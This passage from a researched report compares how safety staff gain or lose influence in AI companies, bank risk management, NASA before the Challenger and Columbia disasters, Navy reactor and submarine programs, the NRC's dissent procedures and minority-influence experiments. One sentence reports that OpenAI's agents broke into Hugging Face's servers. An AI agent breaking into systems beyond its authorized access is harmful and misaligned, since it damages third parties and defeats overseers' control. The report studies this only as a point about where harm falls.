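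Many interviewees thought speaking up was riskier for people from marginalized groups, who could also feel a stronger duty to do it. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that some of the pushback she received reminded her of racist and misogynist online forums, but that she had to answer it gracefully. Many also cited Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the risk. Her case had apparently become a warning to ethics staff at other companies, whether or not Google intended that.

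Some staff took these risks without having an ethics job. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official duties. Several organizations created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Pressing a specific problem could thus win resources, but the volunteers had sometimes risked their careers to get them.

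Dave's resignation made no headlines, and he did not describe giving an ultimatum. Quiet departures like his are another gap in the public record, because a company can lose a demanding employee without refusing a demand. Hirschman would call this exit without voice, and it gives managers little reason to change anything.

### Recent studies and the leading AI companies

Companies have made ethics work more formal since most of these interviews. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025 and found that those since 2023 describe more specialist jobs and established procedures. But more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine people who wrote the review worked at Microsoft, so this finding didn't come only from outside the industry.

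Two studies from 2025 focus more on the people whom ethics staff have to persuade. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* reports interviews with 26 software practitioners, who often gave fairness lower priority than missing features, delivery deadlines and model performance. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* draws on observations of meetings at one organization in 2023. The researchers had hoped to improve the organization's templates and checklists for responsible AI, but found that resistance among the staff meant to use them was the more pressing problem. These findings support the ethics staff's complaints, though the second comes from a single workplace.

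Much less research covers the companies that build the most powerful models. Deng and colleagues found that most studies concerned older kinds of AI, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies to study next. Safety staff at these companies may have more power than the people in these interviews, because safety frameworks tie some decisions to test results and rivals compete to hire them. They also face intense pressure to release models quickly.

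For now, the closest substitute is testimony from individuals such as Nanda. His advice to bring finished code and avoid creating work for other teams resembles what Ali and colleagues heard about reducing friction, so that part of the pattern probably applies at Google DeepMind too. One person's account is much less useful for judging how often safety staff get a launch changed. A researcher could ask a large group of them, anonymously, how many of their warnings changed a release and how many the company overruled.

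## How risk managers in banks gain or lose power

Risk managers in banks estimate how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, set limits, and question colleagues' deals that look too dangerous. Their best work may be preventing a loss, which is harder to see than the profits that lenders and traders bring in. AI safety teams have the same difficulty, but researchers have studied it in banks for much longer.

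### Two banks with the same formal rules

Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Their shorter account for managers, *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's group took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's group outside its own specialities.

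Saxon's risk managers constantly looked for important issues, inside and outside the bank, where they could apply their expertise. They then built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that brought this expertise to other departments. They used what business managers told them and made the findings understandable to everyone, but kept control of the tools' design and introduction. Mikes and colleagues called these four skills trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. Anglo's group was strong in only some of them.

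Hall and colleagues use "toolmaking" to mean adopting, using and reshaping tools, which can be as ordinary as a report. Earlier research had explained experts' influence mainly by their position in the organization and their personal connections. Saxon's group needed connections too, because it had to talk to business managers to learn what they wanted. But a regular report reaches people who would never have called the risk department, and it puts the risk managers' questions in front of them every quarter. A report can also stay in use after a supportive executive leaves, which could have helped the ethics teams at Twitter and Microsoft.

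A comparison of two banks can't show which of the four skills mattered most. It also measures influence by how widely the risk managers were involved, so it doesn't establish that Saxon lost less money than the other bank.

### What makes a tool useful

Risk managers can gain influence by producing numbers quickly. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011), a study of seven banks, describes one chief risk officer who received a list at nine every morning of the bank's largest positions, those that could cost it half a billion in a quarter. Because the board needed his numbers immediately during the financial crisis, he skipped the usual independent price check, which took months, and accepted that they might be wrong. This got him into the board's discussions, and by 2010 colleagues considered him a likely future chief executive.

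Another tool helped engineers compete for money. Mikes (2014), in *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, studied a Canadian power company she called Electroworks. It had hired four consulting firms, one after another, to introduce risk management. According to the man who later ran risk management there, each firm charged $250,000 and left a nice report, but nothing happened. He and a team of two then held workshops in which managers voted anonymously on how likely each risk was, how much damage it could do and how well the company controlled it. The managers discussed their differences and voted again until they agreed.

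The team and the investment department also designed a form on which engineers calculated how much risk a project would remove per dollar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that replacing a transformer costs $2 million and removes 10 points of risk, while trimming trees near power lines costs $500,000 and removes 4. The transformer project removes 5 points per million dollars and the trimming removes 8, so the company's method ranks the trimming first. Engineers had to think about risk to get a budget, so nobody needed to lecture them about it.

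Mikes found that the chief risk officers at Electroworks and at a toy manufacturer never asked for more staff or formal authority. Both remained as influential as before even after their companies eventually moved the job one or two steps further from the chief executive. This is good evidence that a small, modest team can matter. But Mikes chose the two companies because their risk managers had succeeded, so the study would have left out modest teams that everyone ignored. Electroworks also dissolved its investment department once the engineers and executives had learned to use the form the department helped create.

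A good risk tool can still fail if it competes with another department's work. In 2002, a risk team's calculations at a bank that Mikes called Goethebank showed a worsening trend in the insurance division's investments. The bank did nothing until the division's profits had suffered. The head of the team then proposed using the calculations to judge each business's performance. The department that already did this with accounting figures resented the competition and refused to support him. He had no ally who needed his numbers, and he withdrew the proposal and left the bank. At another bank in the study, risk managers got a similar measure adopted by working with the planning staff and presenting it as an addition to their methods.

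Meidell and Kaarbøe (2017), in *How the enterprise risk management function influences decision-making in the organization*, also found that building risk tools over time changed the position of risk staff at a global oil and gas company. The AI ethics staff who automate their tests to save engineers work are making a simple kind of tool. But product teams could ignore a tool such as Facebook's Fairness Flow, whereas engineers at Electroworks needed the form to get a budget.

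### Compliance champion or business partner

Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* asks whether chief risk officers should be "compliance champions" or "business partners". A compliance champion makes sure the bank follows regulators' requirements and has adequate controls, while a business partner helps executives decide which risks are worth taking. Risk managers can lose credibility as advisers if they rely too much on regulators, but too much advising can weaken their ability to police the bank.

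She surveyed and interviewed senior risk staff at 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the financial crisis became apparent. Eight of the chief risk officers were heavily involved in strategy. Four of these worked at banks with elaborate mathematical models of risk, which they used to influence how the bank judged its businesses and where it invested. The other four relied more on long experience of what goes wrong, so technical skill evidently wasn't essential for influence. It wasn't sufficient either, since one bank with good models had a risk officer with comparatively little say in strategy.

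Some of the officers complained that large compliance projects created bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk. But compliance had also given them their position. Mikes later explained that international rules led banks to create risk departments with ample resources, and that risk managers then used this position to extend their work. A risk manager can therefore be a partner to colleagues without depending entirely on their goodwill, while an adviser without that backing has more reason to keep everyone happy.

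Risk managers who act as partners may stop objecting. They may find it hard to condemn a deal they helped to plan, and may hope for a better job from the people who want it. Mikes's survey can't show how often this happened, since it relied heavily on risk officers' accounts of themselves and ended before the losses occurred. Keeping a distance can also be dangerous. At two of the banks in her later study, risk managers confined themselves to measuring quantifiable risks and left strategy to others. Both banks lost heavily in the crisis. A senior risk manager at one of them said of the decisions that might have prevented the losses, "I'm not the person who made those calls." He added that he hadn't suggested them either, because it wasn't his job.

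By drawing this boundary, the risk managers protected themselves from blame, and their departments survived. They kept their resources and access, and one of the chief risk officers reported directly to the chief executive. But they didn't affect the decisions that mattered most. An AI safety team could end up in the same position if it reported test results accurately but never recommended a delay.

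### How lending standards slip

A senior risk officer at a bank known for caution told Mikes that standards weaken in good times. He called this "condition creep" and said, "What was a no-no two years ago suddenly becomes acceptable." When money is plentiful, every bank wants to lend more, and a lender that keeps its old conditions loses business to those that have relaxed theirs. The pay of local business heads depended on the profits they sent to headquarters, so they gained nothing from being careful. He found it very hard to be the first to pull back, and thought corrections would always happen.

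The chief risk officer of the same bank conceded that its caution made it look "horribly conservative" and boring during a boom. In the crisis, colleagues became much more willing to listen. The risk managers used this to get their questions into the annual planning process, knowing that they might lose this influence when conditions improved. They thought the best time to ask for a permanent rule was when everyone was frightened, which is similar to Nanda's point that organizations change policy in a crisis.

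At another of the banks, the risk department had to approve every deal, because the bank made loans of close to a billion dollars to companies in fast-growing economies and a single bad one could have destroyed it. The deputy chief risk officer recalled refusing to lend to a sugar company whose finances looked excellent, because its business depended on government subsidies. Colleagues grumbled about the decision, and nobody congratulated him when the subsidies later ended and the company failed.

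The chief credit officer held long meetings with the people who brought in deals, partly to learn when enthusiasm or the prospect of a reward was affecting their judgment. He told them in advance which trends would make him stricter, so they watched for the same signs and expected to hear from him when those signs appeared. A strict position probably causes less resentment if colleagues know what will trigger it. But the bank's owners also had an unusually clear reason to tolerate refusals, since one mistake could have ruined them. The officer also chose the sugar loan as an example himself, and he didn't mention any borrowers he had turned away who went on to prosper.

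### Do powerful risk managers reduce risk?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) tested whether banks with stronger risk managers are safer, which interviews can't settle. They studied large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, and built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk management. The index was based on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

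Pay can indicate power because it shows how much a company values someone, and it is harder to fake than a title. The main outcome was "tail risk", measured as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

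Cautious banks may simply choose strong risk managers. If so, the same caution would explain both the well-paid risk officer and the safer loans, and promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture but not the effect of changes in it. For example, a new chief executive who is worried about risk might promote the risk officer and also cut dangerous lending, which might have fallen without the promotion.

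Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Here too, the reporting line may not have caused the better results, but the finding fits what happened at Microsoft, where the ethics team answered to an executive under orders to ship quickly.

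Appointing a risk officer and a committee is not enough to make a company safer. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, noted that surveys measure how many companies have adopted such arrangements but not how good they are, and that academic studies had yet to confirm whether risk management practices add value. In studying many disasters, they repeatedly found that decision makers had failed to act on early warnings. They concluded that risk management must be "forceful and intrusive". Mikes's humble risk officers could be intrusive too. In the Electroworks workshops, managers had to expose their assumptions to their colleagues, even though the person running the meeting had little authority over them.

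### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. In 2004 his team examined how the bank's staff sold its products. By his account, he warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast, that its sales culture had outrun its controls and that people there were unwilling to challenge decisions. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. Moore said the bank then gave the top risk job to a sales executive who had never been a risk manager.

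Moore brought a legal claim as a whistleblower, and HBOS settled it on terms that restricted what he could say. He made his allegations public in evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, after HBOS had nearly collapsed and Lloyds had taken it over. HBOS replied that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated the allegations and found no merit in them. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the bank's regulator, the Financial Services Authority, denied the allegations but resigned the day after they became public.

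Later inquiries were much harsher about the bank than KPMG had been. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the risk function a "cardinal area of weakness". Its report, *An accident waiting to happen*, found that the function had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. The group's risk directors lacked experience in risk management and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A 2015 review by British regulators blamed the board and senior managers for the bank's failure and criticized the Financial Services Authority's supervision.

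These findings support Moore's description of the bank, but they don't prove why Crosby dismissed him. Some of his warnings also concerned problems that didn't bring HBOS down. His team's best-known work was on sales to ordinary customers, but the bank's worst losses came from lending to companies, particularly on commercial property, and it also relied too much on short-term borrowing. His broader warning about growth was closer to what caused the bank's failure.

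Moore pressed hard and lost his job, which fits the argument against strict positions. But for more than three years afterwards, HBOS had risk directors whom its leaders found acceptable, and they didn't stop the lending either. Some may have tried, but the Commission's account suggests that holding the job gave them little chance of succeeding, because the lending divisions held the power and controlled the better careers.

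### What carries over to AI companies

Much of the advice for risk managers would suit an AI safety team. The team can build a tool that colleagues need for their own work, keep control of the tool's design, and say early what would make the team object. Competition also erodes standards in both industries. Ashby, in *The 2007-09 Banking Crisis*, noted that many financial institutions had found it hard to stay out of risky activities, and AI companies cite competition from rivals as a reason for loosening their safety frameworks.

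Bank risk managers have much more outside support than AI safety teams do. Regulators expect banks to have a risk function, inspect it, and require banks to hold capital (funds that can absorb losses) in proportion to their risks. A business that wants to grow therefore needs capital, so the risk manager's figures become part of its plan. No equivalent requirement makes riskier AI models more expensive to release, and AI safety teams rely mainly on frameworks that their own companies wrote and can rewrite. But banks' risk managers can't count too heavily on regulators either, since HBOS had one throughout.

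Banks can also check many of their predictions. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year and 400 default instead of 200, the risk managers know that the model was wrong. An AI safety team can check its predictions about some ordinary failures, such as how often users get past a filter, but it can't do this for a catastrophe. Suppose the safety team puts the chance of disaster at one in 50 for each release, while the product team puts it at one in 1,000. Ten releases in a row would be safe 82% of the time if the safety team were right and 99% of the time if the product team were. Ten safe releases would therefore be very weak evidence about who was right, although colleagues might well conclude that the safety team had been wrong ten times.

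Bankers face the same problem because financial crises are too rare to test a model on properly. But a bank usually loses money on its own bad loans, so its executives have some reason of their own to listen to risk managers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, much of the harm fell on another company. An AI safety team often has to ask its employer to give up revenue to protect people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. That is a harder case to make than a risk manager's, which rests on estimates of the bank's own losses.

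## NASA's safety staff before and after the shuttle disasters

The losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 left clearer evidence than most bank failures, because official investigators questioned the people involved and published their memos. Each accident killed seven astronauts. In both cases, engineers had known about the underlying fault for years, and NASA had reviewed it and kept flying.

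### The seal problem on Challenger

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the steel segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. The designers expected that hot gas would never reach either ring. In 1977, four years before the first flight, a test by the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, showed that pressure bent the joint open instead of pressing it shut, so the backup ring could lose contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". His branch chief sent his superiors two memos, one of which warned of "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found no reply to either memo.

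On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. NASA did not discuss this at the review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. NASA approved the next launch on that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, although the gas had damaged it too.

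One of NASA's own safety checks probably made the problem worse. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by forcing air between the rings. When NASA raised the pressure to make the test more reliable, the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas could reach them through the holes. The joints between segments had ring damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half the flights after the change. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

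Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint" after the 1985 damage. It was supposed to stop further flights until NASA fixed the problem or justified flying with it, but he waived it for each of the next six flights. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who made the request, why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry dated January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

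### Normalization of deviance, step by step

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan traced the same sequence through years of decisions about the boosters.

1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as damage to a ring that hot gas should never have reached.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk has increased, for example by filing a problem report.
3. They investigate, work out a cause and estimate how bad the damage could get.
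4. They officially accept the risk and record their reasons.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back.

Engineers then treat the safe return as evidence for the next decision. They compare new damage with the damage they have already accepted, rather than with the original design, which allowed none. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", because NASA lowered its standards a little each time it got away with a flight.

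Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to meet the schedule. A waiver was an ordinary NASA procedure with its own paperwork, and some of the engineers who later opposed the launch had helped to justify earlier ones. Vaughan later compared the two accidents and described both as a "gradual slide into disaster", in which technical experts repeatedly reclassified warning signs as normal. She added that a long decline gives people many chances to intervene.

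NASA broke some of its own procedures. Marshall was required to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and it didn't. But information was also lost without anyone breaking a rule. After a flight in January 1985, the coldest so far, Thiokol warned that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the rings. Marshall included the warning in its 18-page briefing. The version of the analysis that reached NASA's most senior review was one page long and didn't mention temperature.

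### The call on the eve of launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a conference call that it should not launch with the rubber O-rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, but one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

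The Rogers Commission reconstructed the argument that followed. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When they rejoined the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

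Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern.

The people on the call compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. A safety analyst with a list of past flights could have worked this out before the call.

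Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company in effect had sign-off power, but it gave that power up. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". If they had held firm, NASA would almost certainly have postponed the launch. Their earlier concessions had made holding firm harder. Thiokol had certified flight after flight with damaged rings and had called the condition undesirable but acceptable, so Mulloy could reasonably ask why the company was objecting now.

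### The "silent" safety program

Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference held the night before Challenger's launch. The Rogers Commission wrote in its report's chapter "The Silent Safety Program" that it was surprised to realize, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

NASA had few safety staff before the Challenger disaster. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety throughout NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the director of reliability reported to the head of engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that the director was supposed to check. After NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, it launched more often while Marshall's safety staff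 shrank. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times in its first years stopped meeting at about the same time.

The safety staff had also given up some of their own information. In 1983 Johnson's safety director proposed streamlining the system by having the other centers stop reporting most of their problems to the program's managers there, and the program agreed. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability, conceded that his staff had all the data on ring damage but had never put it together, and said the trend would have been obvious if they had.

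Nobody overruled the safety staff about Challenger's seals, because they had lost their influence before the argument started. NASA had cut their numbers and put them under the people whose work they checked. Neither a strict position nor concessions to the launch managers explains most of their loss of influence.

### Columbia and the staff who depended on the program

NASA responded to the Rogers Commission by creating a safety office at headquarters. The office did not directly control the safety staff at the space centers, who still got most of their funding from the programs they were checking. Congress's auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during reentry on February 1.

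Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), it had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which investigators had visible evidence. Managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. After a strike in October 2002, NASA approved the next flight for reasons that the head of Columbia's mission management team later called "lousy". The sequence closely matches Vaughan's account of the O-rings.

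While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused unless the engineers could show that the crew was in danger, which was what they needed the pictures to find out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) said an effective safety culture would do the opposite, because an organization running such risks should require proof that an operation is safe. Seventeen years earlier, Thiokol's engineers had likewise been expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

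The board found that the safety staff's jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to question, because programs "bought" as much safety work as their budgets allowed. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. One official at Johnson represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at important reviews, and had to independently assess his own activities. NASA had also issued waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

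The headquarters safety office had formal power to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but it could not do its own detailed analysis. Safety staff therefore had to choose between "rubber-stamping" the program's work and trying to win arguments in meetings against people who nearly always knew more.

### Woods's four requirements

David Woods, an Ohio State University professor who studies how complex organizations fail, drew a more general theory from this record. He told a US Senate committee in October 2003 that a safety group must be independent, involved, informed and informative.

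An independent safety group can challenge senior managers' assumptions without risking its budget or its leaders' jobs. An involved group takes part in everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers and deciding what counts as an anomaly. An informed group knows how people really do the work, including the shortcuts they take. An informative group can tell leaders something they don't already know, early enough for them to act on it.

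Safety staff find it hard to be both independent and closely involved in the work. A group with its own offices, managers and money can say no, but colleagues have less reason to tell it about half-finished work. It hears about problems late, often from slides someone else prepared, and then looks like an outsider who doesn't understand the job. A group that works beside engineers every day learns much more, but it also shares their deadlines and helps write the reasons for going ahead, so it may find those reasons hard to reject. Bank risk managers who help plan a deal have the same difficulty.

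Woods proposed that Congress fund NASA's safety organization directly and help choose its leaders, because he expected senior managers to try to dominate it from time to time. Within NASA, the group would take part in ordinary work by deciding on waivers and standards, rather than by helping a program defend its schedule. He also pointed out that organizations most need to invest in safety when they are under the greatest pressure, which is when they feel least able to do so.

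On this theory, a safety group's strictness matters less than whether it has the means to be strict. A poorly informed group will lose arguments to people with better data even if it refuses to compromise, while a well-informed group that depends on its managers will learn which objections they can tolerate. The AI teams described earlier usually lacked at least one of Woods's four requirements. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was involved in product design but depended on an executive under orders to ship. OpenAI's outside assessors have more independence, but the company decides what they can see and which employees they can talk to. However, Woods worked backwards from accidents and did not compare organizations that met his requirements with similar ones that didn't. His theory explains NASA's failures well, but predicting which organizations will avoid such failures would be a stronger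 test.

### Strict standards in the US Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for organizations that had managed comparable dangers better, and found two in the US Navy. Naval Reactors is responsible for the Navy's shipboard nuclear reactors, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, a program to prevent submarines from flooding, began two months after the Navy lost the USS Thresher in 1963. The only submarine the Navy has lost since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, did not have SUBSAFE certification.

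Both programs are strict, and neither relies on goodwill. SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can't relax a requirement without approval from both the organization in charge of the technical requirements and another that checks compliance. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the first was his own office in the Naval Sea Systems Command. AI companies, by contrast, wrote their own safety frameworks and have since loosened parts of them.

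Naval Reactors has even firmer legal backing. President Reagan set out its powers in a 1982 executive order, which Congress later made law. The program belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and its director serves for at least eight years, so a director can refuse a request and still be in office after the people who resented the refusal have left. By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness team had three leaders in less than three years.

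The Navy also avoided the conflict between independence and involvement. In Naval Reactors, the engineers who set the technical requirements are themselves responsible for safety, so they don't have to persuade a separate decision maker to listen. They take part in the work every day but are not responsible for its cost or schedule. The director's staff encourage minority opinions, and if nobody dissents, managers are supposed to examine the decision critically themselves.

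The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The reviews may not explain the whole difference, because the military and commercial launches may have used different rockets and carried different cargo.

The Navy comparison has a similar weakness, because the board chose programs that it already knew had done well. SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure and was not racing a rival company. The Navy also had decades of experience with its reactors, whereas AI companies replace their most capable models within months. Still, these programs are good evidence against the claim that an uncompromising safety group must lose its influence. The government made sure that colleagues could not bypass the safety groups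 before any particular dispute began.

NASA began studying SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, in August 2002. It published the *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) on December 20, six weeks before Columbia broke up.

### What became of NASA's independent authority

The board recommended that an independent technical authority own NASA's technical requirements and decide on all waivers to them. It warned that the changes it proposed would be "internally resisted". Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, told a House hearing that NASA should not depend on senior managers stepping in once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed", SpaceNews reported. He wanted a regular process to settle such disputes without those managers.

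NASA set up the authority in early 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, thought it too separate from the engineers who did the work. By 2006 NASA had moved most of the authority to the space centers, giving up some independence for more involvement. Engineering, safety and health officials at the centers now hold that authority, and they can appeal a disagreement as far as the administrator. Their funding is still separate from that of the programs they oversee, a protection NASA's safety staff lacked before Columbia.

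The first serious test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another part of the external fuel tank that could shed foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July.

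The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, for the reason Feynman gave. But his decision was a clear improvement on those of 1986 and 2003. He knew about the objections, and the objectors had the relevant data and told everyone what risk they could accept and why. They were strict about danger to the crew but flexible about danger to the vehicle.

### Formal procedures for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has written procedures for staff who disagree with its decisions. An employee whose approval a document needs can withhold it and record the reasons. Managers must answer in writing, but they can still issue the document. An employee can also file a "differing professional opinion" against an established decision. A panel, with one member chosen from names the employee has suggested, then examines the opinion,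 and the employee can appeal the result.

Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used both procedures. He argued that Diablo Canyon should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal in 2014. Unlike the memos about Challenger's seals, Peck's objection got a reasoned answer from people who understood the subject, but it didn't change the decision. In 2016 seven NRC engineers went outside the internal procedures and, as private citizens, petitioned the agency to make plants fix an electrical weakness or shut down.

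Employees with a written right to dissent can still be afraid to use it. The NRC forbids retaliation, but surveys of its staff have found employees who doubt that they can disagree without hurting their careers, and in 2018 the agency completed a study of reprisal and its "chilling effect". Such surveys measure employees' expectations and beliefs about retaliation, which is hard to prove when it takes the form of a poor performance review. Staff who go outside the agency may face greater risks. In 2012, Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, sent Congress a letter about the risk that a dam failure would flood a nuclear plant. The agency's inspector general then opened a criminal investigation of him, but prosecutors declined to bring charges.

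NASA had a confidential safety reporting system before the Columbia disaster, but it did not get the engineers' concerns about the wing to the people in charge. A channel that only passes on a complaint can leave it unanswered. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) therefore recommends that a government AI project have a dissent channel that must resolve each concern. A representative would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. Anonymity would be harder to keep in a small technical team, where colleagues can often guess who knew about a problem.

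In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from Challenger and other disasters to AI more broadly. They recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan. Both might have helped Boisjoly, who warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in July 1985 that the seals could cost lives. Six months later, the same vice president set aside his engineers' objections and supported the launch.

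## Experiments and surveys on dissent in groups and at work

Psychologists can test how firmness affects a dissenter's influence by giving one or two members of a small group a script and varying how firmly they stick to it. They can't rerun a real decision, such as the call on the eve of Challenger's launch, to see whether Roger Boisjoly would have won by arguing differently. Other researchers have surveyed workplaces, where the dissenters and their managers are real but much else differs from one case to the next.

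### Calling blue slides green

In many early experiments on social pressure, researchers studied why individuals give in to a majority. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici studied how people with no authority or credibility sometimes persuade everyone else, and he attributed their influence to consistency. According to *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), he expected minorities to have an effect because they create a conflict and refuse every compromise.

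In 1969 Moscovici and two colleagues showed groups of six people 36 blue slides of varying brightness and asked them to name the colour of each. Two people in each group were secretly working for the researchers. In one version of the experiment these two called every slide green, and in another they called 24 green and 12 blue.

The four real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time with the consistent pair, 1.25% with the inconsistent pair and 0.25% without confederates. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* adds that 32% of the participants who faced the consistent pair said "green" at least once. Those participants must have said it about nine times each on average, so the 8.42% came from a minority who gave way repeatedly.

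In 1976 Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment and added groups in which four confederates faced two real participants. The table shows how often the real participants said "green". Without confederates, they said it 1.22% of the time.

| Confederates | Always said "green" | Sometimes said "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six | 10.07% | 0.75% |
| Four of six | 40.16% | 12.07% |

A consistent minority had less effect than even an inconsistent majority, and an inconsistent minority had no measurable effect. This fits the argument that colleagues learn to discount a team that gives way. But the confederates changed their answers for no apparent reason, so they are a poor model of a safety team that drops one demand and explains why.

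### Firm but not rigid

A 1974 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues separated consistency from repetition. Participants could name more than one colour per slide. Some confederates said "green" every time, while others followed a pattern, such as calling the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue. The confederates who followed a pattern had more influence, and participants thought them more confident. Their answers changed, but the principle behind the changes was easy to see. The bank credit officer who announced in advance which trends would make him stricter gave his colleagues the same kind of pattern to recognize.

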